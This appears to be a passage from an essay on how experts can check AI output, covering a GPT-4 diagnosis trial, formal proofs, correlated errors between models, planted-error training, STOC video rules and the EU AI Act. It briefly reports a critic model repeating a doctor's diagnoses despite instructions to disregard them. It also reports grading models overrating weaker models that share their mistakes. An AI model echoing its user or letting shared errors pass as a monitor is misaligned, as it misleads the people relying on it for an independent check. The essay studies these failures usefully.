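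Doctors scored 75% before they saw any AI output, 82% when the model's answer came after their own, and 85% when it came first. The three-point gap between the two orders could easily be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the model's answer first scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026).

This result may not count against letting the expert go first, because the trial did not measure how often doctors caught GPT-4's errors. GPT-4 alone scored 87%, so a doctor could do well simply by deferring to it. An order that made doctors more deferential could have raised their scores while making them worse at catching errors. In the group that answered first, the model's comments may have made some answers worse. After doctors saw the comments, their scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases but fell in 8%.

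The trial also showed that the doctor's answer can influence a language model used as a critic. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases where the doctor had answered first, compared with 3% where the model had answered first. The researchers had told the model to disregard the doctor's answer when forming its own, but this did not always work. A doctor who sees her own three diagnoses on the model's list may take them as confirmation, although the model may only be repeating her.

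A designer could avoid this by having the model analyse the case before it receives the doctor's answer, and by hiding that analysis until the doctor has committed to an answer. Neither opinion could then influence the other. The trial did not test this arrangement.

Models can also comment on work that people finished long ago. Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos Preview to search 281 open-source projects for security flaws, and the model flagged 23,019 possible ones. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026), outside security firms reviewed 1,900 of these and confirmed 1,726, or 91%. A programmer therefore has much better reason to take such warnings seriously than a radiologist had with the old mammography prompts.

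But by late May 2026 nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed the other 21,119 flaws the model reported, because there were too few reviewers. If those reports were as accurate as the reviewed ones, about 1,900 were false alarms. The figures also don't measure how many flaws the model missed, so a programmer should not treat code as safe just because the model found nothing in it.

In 2026 STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, offered authors an optional review of their mathematics by a tool built on Google's Gemini model. The organisers did not pass these reviews to the committee that selects papers. This seems sensible, because the author knows the proof best and can judge whether an objection is right, while a busy committee member might accept it without checking.

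### Computer-checked proofs

In mathematics and programming, experts can get an independent check that is stricter than anything a navigator had. The model writes a proof in a formal language, and a small program called a proof checker tests whether every step follows from the rules of logic. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if the model makes things up, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

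Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude wrote such proofs for 123 open-source software libraries. Developers were already testing these libraries by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether any cause a crash. A proof can cover every possible input, while fuzzing can cover only a tiny share of them. There are about 18 quintillion different eight-byte inputs, and a computer that tried a billion every second would need almost 600 years to finish.

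Claude's proofs cover 239 of these test programs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that each program will finish without a crash or a memory error on any input under 64 megabytes. The work took a few weeks, and Claude also fixed bugs it found, some of which had gone unnoticed for years.

The guarantee applies to a mathematical model of one type of processor and operating system and does not rule out other kinds of bug. A payroll program that deducts the same tax twice can run smoothly. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls this mistake a logic bug, because the software breaks an unstated rule about how it should work. Automated tools rarely detect logic bugs, since nothing visibly fails.

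A proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that it proves what the user wanted. Suppose a hospital asks for a dosing program and a proof that it never recommends more than the maximum safe dose. A program that always recommends a dose of zero meets that requirement, so the checker will accept the proof. It will also accept a proof based on the wrong maximum if someone entered the figure in the wrong units.

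Only a person who knows what the program is for can notice these problems. If the same model writes the program and the statement, it can make the same mistake in both, and the proof will still succeed.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who write for a company that sells verification, agree in *The proof is in the spec* that AI-written proofs are excellent for finding bugs, but argue that the hard part is now deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make. Gunton (2026) gives an example in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*. SP1 Hypercube produces cryptographic proofs that a program ran correctly. In October 2025, its developer announced a project with a security firm to verify all of the system's core components. The project proved strong properties of certain parts, but the system still had a bug.

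Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* reports a decade of experience with verified code, much of it in cryptography. Large verified components remained free of bugs, but bugs kept appearing in the unverified code that connected them to other software. Developers and users often found these bugs by reading and testing the code. An expert can therefore skip checking the part a proof covers, as long as she knows where that part ends.

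Experts can also ask a model to build a checking tool instead of asking it whether some work is correct. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes how the security firm Trail of Bits prepared to review Miden, a system with its own programming language and almost no tools for analysing it. The firm spent six months having AI agents build the tools, which exposed a flaw that would have let an attacker forge signatures and steal users' money. An expert can test such a tool on known bugs before relying on it, which she cannot do with a single answer from a chatbot.

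Most professional work has no equivalent of a formal proof, because nobody can state in logic what makes a diagnosis correct or an auditor's judgment fair. Ordinary software can check parts of a model's answer, such as whether a dose is within the usual range, but not whether the patient needs the drug.

### Sources and second models

The nearest substitute in medicine or law is a source that the expert can open and read. A navigator can check a satellite position against a lighthouse that the receiver did not select, but a language model often selects the passages it cites. The physicians in the experiment by Chanda and colleagues seem to have often mistaken a passage on the right topic for one that supported the model's answer. A designer could have a separate search select the passages without access to the model's answer. The expert would then be more likely to see evidence against that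 answer.

Another option is to have a second model check the first, but this helps only if the two make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had picked among the three wrong answers at random, they would have agreed a third of the time.

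Suppose that two models each get 900 of 1,000 such questions right, and that the second is wrong on half of the questions the first gets wrong. With the 60% figure, the results would be:

| Result | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both right | 850 |
| Only the first right | 50 |
| Only the second right | 50 |
| Both wrong, with different answers | 20 |
| Both wrong, with the same answer | 30 |

The models disagree on 120 questions, including 70 of the first model's 100 errors. An expert who examines only the disagreements can find most of the errors with about an eighth of the work. But she will miss the 30 errors on which the models agree, and she may trust those answers more than if she had used only one model. If the models' errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on only about ten questions and would give the same wrong answer on about three. The assumption that the second model fails on half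 of the first one's errors therefore matters even more than the 60%, and an organisation would have to measure that share on its own work.

Choosing a model from another company does not guarantee different mistakes. Models from the same company shared more errors, but one pair from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. The models in the study are older than today's, but this pattern suggests that a second model will not become a more independent check as models improve.

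Kim and colleagues also had one model grade others. The grading model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted their wrong answers whenever it had made the same mistake. A hospital that uses a strong model to test a cheaper assistant may therefore think the assistant is safer than it is.

### Signs of doubt

Designers can have a language model output a confidence rating with its answers, or have a program check the answers for inconsistencies. Everett and colleagues found that GPT-4 could suggest different diagnoses to different doctors who had entered the same case. They consider this a reliability problem, and it is one for a doctor who sees only one answer. But a designer could also use these differences as a warning by running each case several times and showing the doctor where the answers differ.

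Such a warning would catch only errors that vary from one run to the next. If a model has learned something false, it may repeat the mistake every time, and the consistent answers would look reassuring.

People seem to respond to inconsistencies they can see, such as an explanation that contradicts itself. The evidence for having the assistant state its confidence is weaker. People relied too much on the assistant that Jain and colleagues tested, but it gave an explanation along with its confidence, and the explanation may have caused the overreliance.

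The usefulness of a model's signs of doubt depends on how often they accompany its wrong answers. If a model marks 20 of its 100 answers as doubtful, and these include seven of its ten errors, an expert can catch those seven by checking only the marked answers. The other 80 contain only three errors, and she will have little reason to look for them.

### Practice and planted errors

An assistant can keep its users practising by giving them hints instead of finished answers. Bastani and colleagues (2025) compared two chatbot designs in secondary-school mathematics. Pupils who used an ordinary chatbot did better than pupils without AI on practice problems, but worse on a later exam that they took on their own. A tutor version that gave hints prepared with teachers' help largely avoided this loss.

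The pupils were learning a skill for the first time, so the result applies more to trainees than to experts. A lawyer with 20 years' experience who wants a draft contract will not put up with hints. She could instead do some of her work without the model, but she would have to choose that work carefully. If she uses one model for research, drafting and advice, she could write a letter unaided every day and still get no practice at judging a legal argument.

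Software could also test doctors much as airport security tests screeners with false bombs. It could change a dose or delete the word "not" in one of the model's drafts, wait to see whether the doctor corrects it, and then reveal the change. Language models make this easy because they can write new errors on request, which would also keep doctors from memorising a fixed set.

In the trials by Qazi, Biro and their colleagues, doctors failed to correct many planted errors. The trials used these errors to measure performance, and they do not show whether doctors would get better at catching real errors if they regularly met planted ones and got feedback. Errors that a model is asked to write may also be easier to spot than its unintentional ones, which may fit smoothly into the text.

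Planting errors in real documents is riskier than showing a false bomb, which exists only on a screen. If a doctor overlooks a false dose and the software fails to remove it, a patient could receive that dose. The software would have to hold every altered draft until it restores the original text. Programmers could run the same exercise more safely on a copy of their code that never reaches users.

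### Explaining the work on video

Institutions can also require people to show that they understand what they submit. STOC requires authors to submit a 20-to-30-minute video with every paper for its 2027 conference. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* explains that the video is required because AI tools have made it much easier to produce papers that solve important problems without the authors understanding them. Authors and reviewers may both use language models if they disclose it.

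A listed author has to appear in the video and present the work in person. Reviewers do not have to watch it, but under STOC's *Author Video Instructions* they may reject a paper because of a poor talk alone.

This resembles the question Carol used to discover the skill loss at the Finnish accounting firm. An author who cannot explain the central idea of a proof is unlikely to notice a mistake in it, though understanding the idea does not guarantee catching a wrong step on page 60. A recording is also easier to pass than Carol's question, because an author can rehearse a script that a model wrote and nobody can interrupt with a follow-up.

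Watching the videos takes time too. STOC lists 1,665 submissions, and its committee has 99 members. If the videos average 25 minutes and one member watches each, every member will spend about seven hours watching. If three members watch each video, that rises to about 21 hours. The organisers describe the new rules as experiments and will announce the accepted papers on 1 February 2027.

### A legal duty to be aware

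Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, a company must supply the system in a way that enables those people to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on the system too much. They must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it.

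Article 14 does not apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU law already regulates. These dates come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The article also covers only high-risk systems, so it will not apply to many everyday chatbot uses.

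In experiments, awareness of automation bias gave little protection to Skitka's students or to the doctors with AI training in Qazi's first trial. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law concentrates on the companies that provide AI systems and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a manufacturer's warning does not give a doctor more time when her hospital decides how many cases she must review in an hour.

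Article 14 has a much stronger rule for systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This is a specific action that an inspector can check. But the law exempts police, border, migration and asylum authorities where the requirement would be disproportionate.

### The cost in time

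The main practical objection to these features is that people will avoid them because they take time. The trial by Everett and colleagues gives this some support. Doctors who answered before seeing the model's analysis took 57 seconds longer per case on average, although that difference could be due to chance. Six of the 43 did not follow the instructions in every case, and some pasted in only the case and left out their own answers. The doctors were in a paid session with a facilitator, and those in a busy clinic would probably skip the step more often.

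The delay may be worthwhile if the model is wrong often enough. Suppose it is wrong in ten of 100 cases, and answering first helps a doctor catch two more of those errors. At 57 extra seconds a case, she spends 95 minutes catching them, or about 48 minutes each. If a better model is wrong in only one case in 100, and answering first helps her catch the same share of errors, each additional catch takes about eight hours. That could still be worthwhile if the error is a missed cancer, but probably not if it is a clumsy sentence in a letter.

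Designers can therefore save the slow steps for decisions where a mistake would do serious harm, or where the doctor's and the model's independent answers differ. They can also have the software hide the model's answer until the doctor has entered hers. Some checks take the expert almost no effort once someone has set them up. A proof checker, for example, runs automatically, so she does not have to remember to use it.

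People may also object less than expected if the extra step gives them something useful. In Everett's trial, 98% of the doctors who answered before seeing the tool's answer said they enjoyed working with it, and 95% said they would use it in their daily work. But they had volunteered for a study of AI, and most were already open to using it.

### Work the expert cannot follow

A more fundamental objection is that an expert cannot check work she does not understand. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. Mathematicians needed months to verify the original 129-page proof from 1995, and nobody is going to read the 13 million lines of Claude's proof.

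The checker has confirmed every step of the proof, so mathematicians do not have to. The theorem fits on one line: no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A mathematician can confirm that Claude proved the right statement by reading the formal version of that line and the definitions behind it, which is a much smaller task than checking the proof.

This works less well for software, where the statement being proved may be long and technical. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about AI-written proofs but gains little confidence from hearing that a system is "formally verified", because people use the phrase for many different things. An expert who cannot read the statement has to trust someone else's description of what was proved.

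Checking an answer can be far easier than producing it, even without a formal proof. An engineer could have exposed the Sleipner error with a short hand calculation, without following the computer's analysis. A doctor may be unable to explain how a model recognized a rare disease, but she can order a blood test that would confirm or exclude it. Because the test doesn't depend on the model's reasoning, it works equally well when the model's diagnostic ability exceeds hers.

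In some work, experts have no quick way to check a model's output. If a model recommends a treatment plan for reasons the doctor cannot follow, and the result will not be clear for ten years, her approval adds little protection. A hospital would learn more by testing the model on past patients whose outcomes are known, provided the model was not trained on their records.
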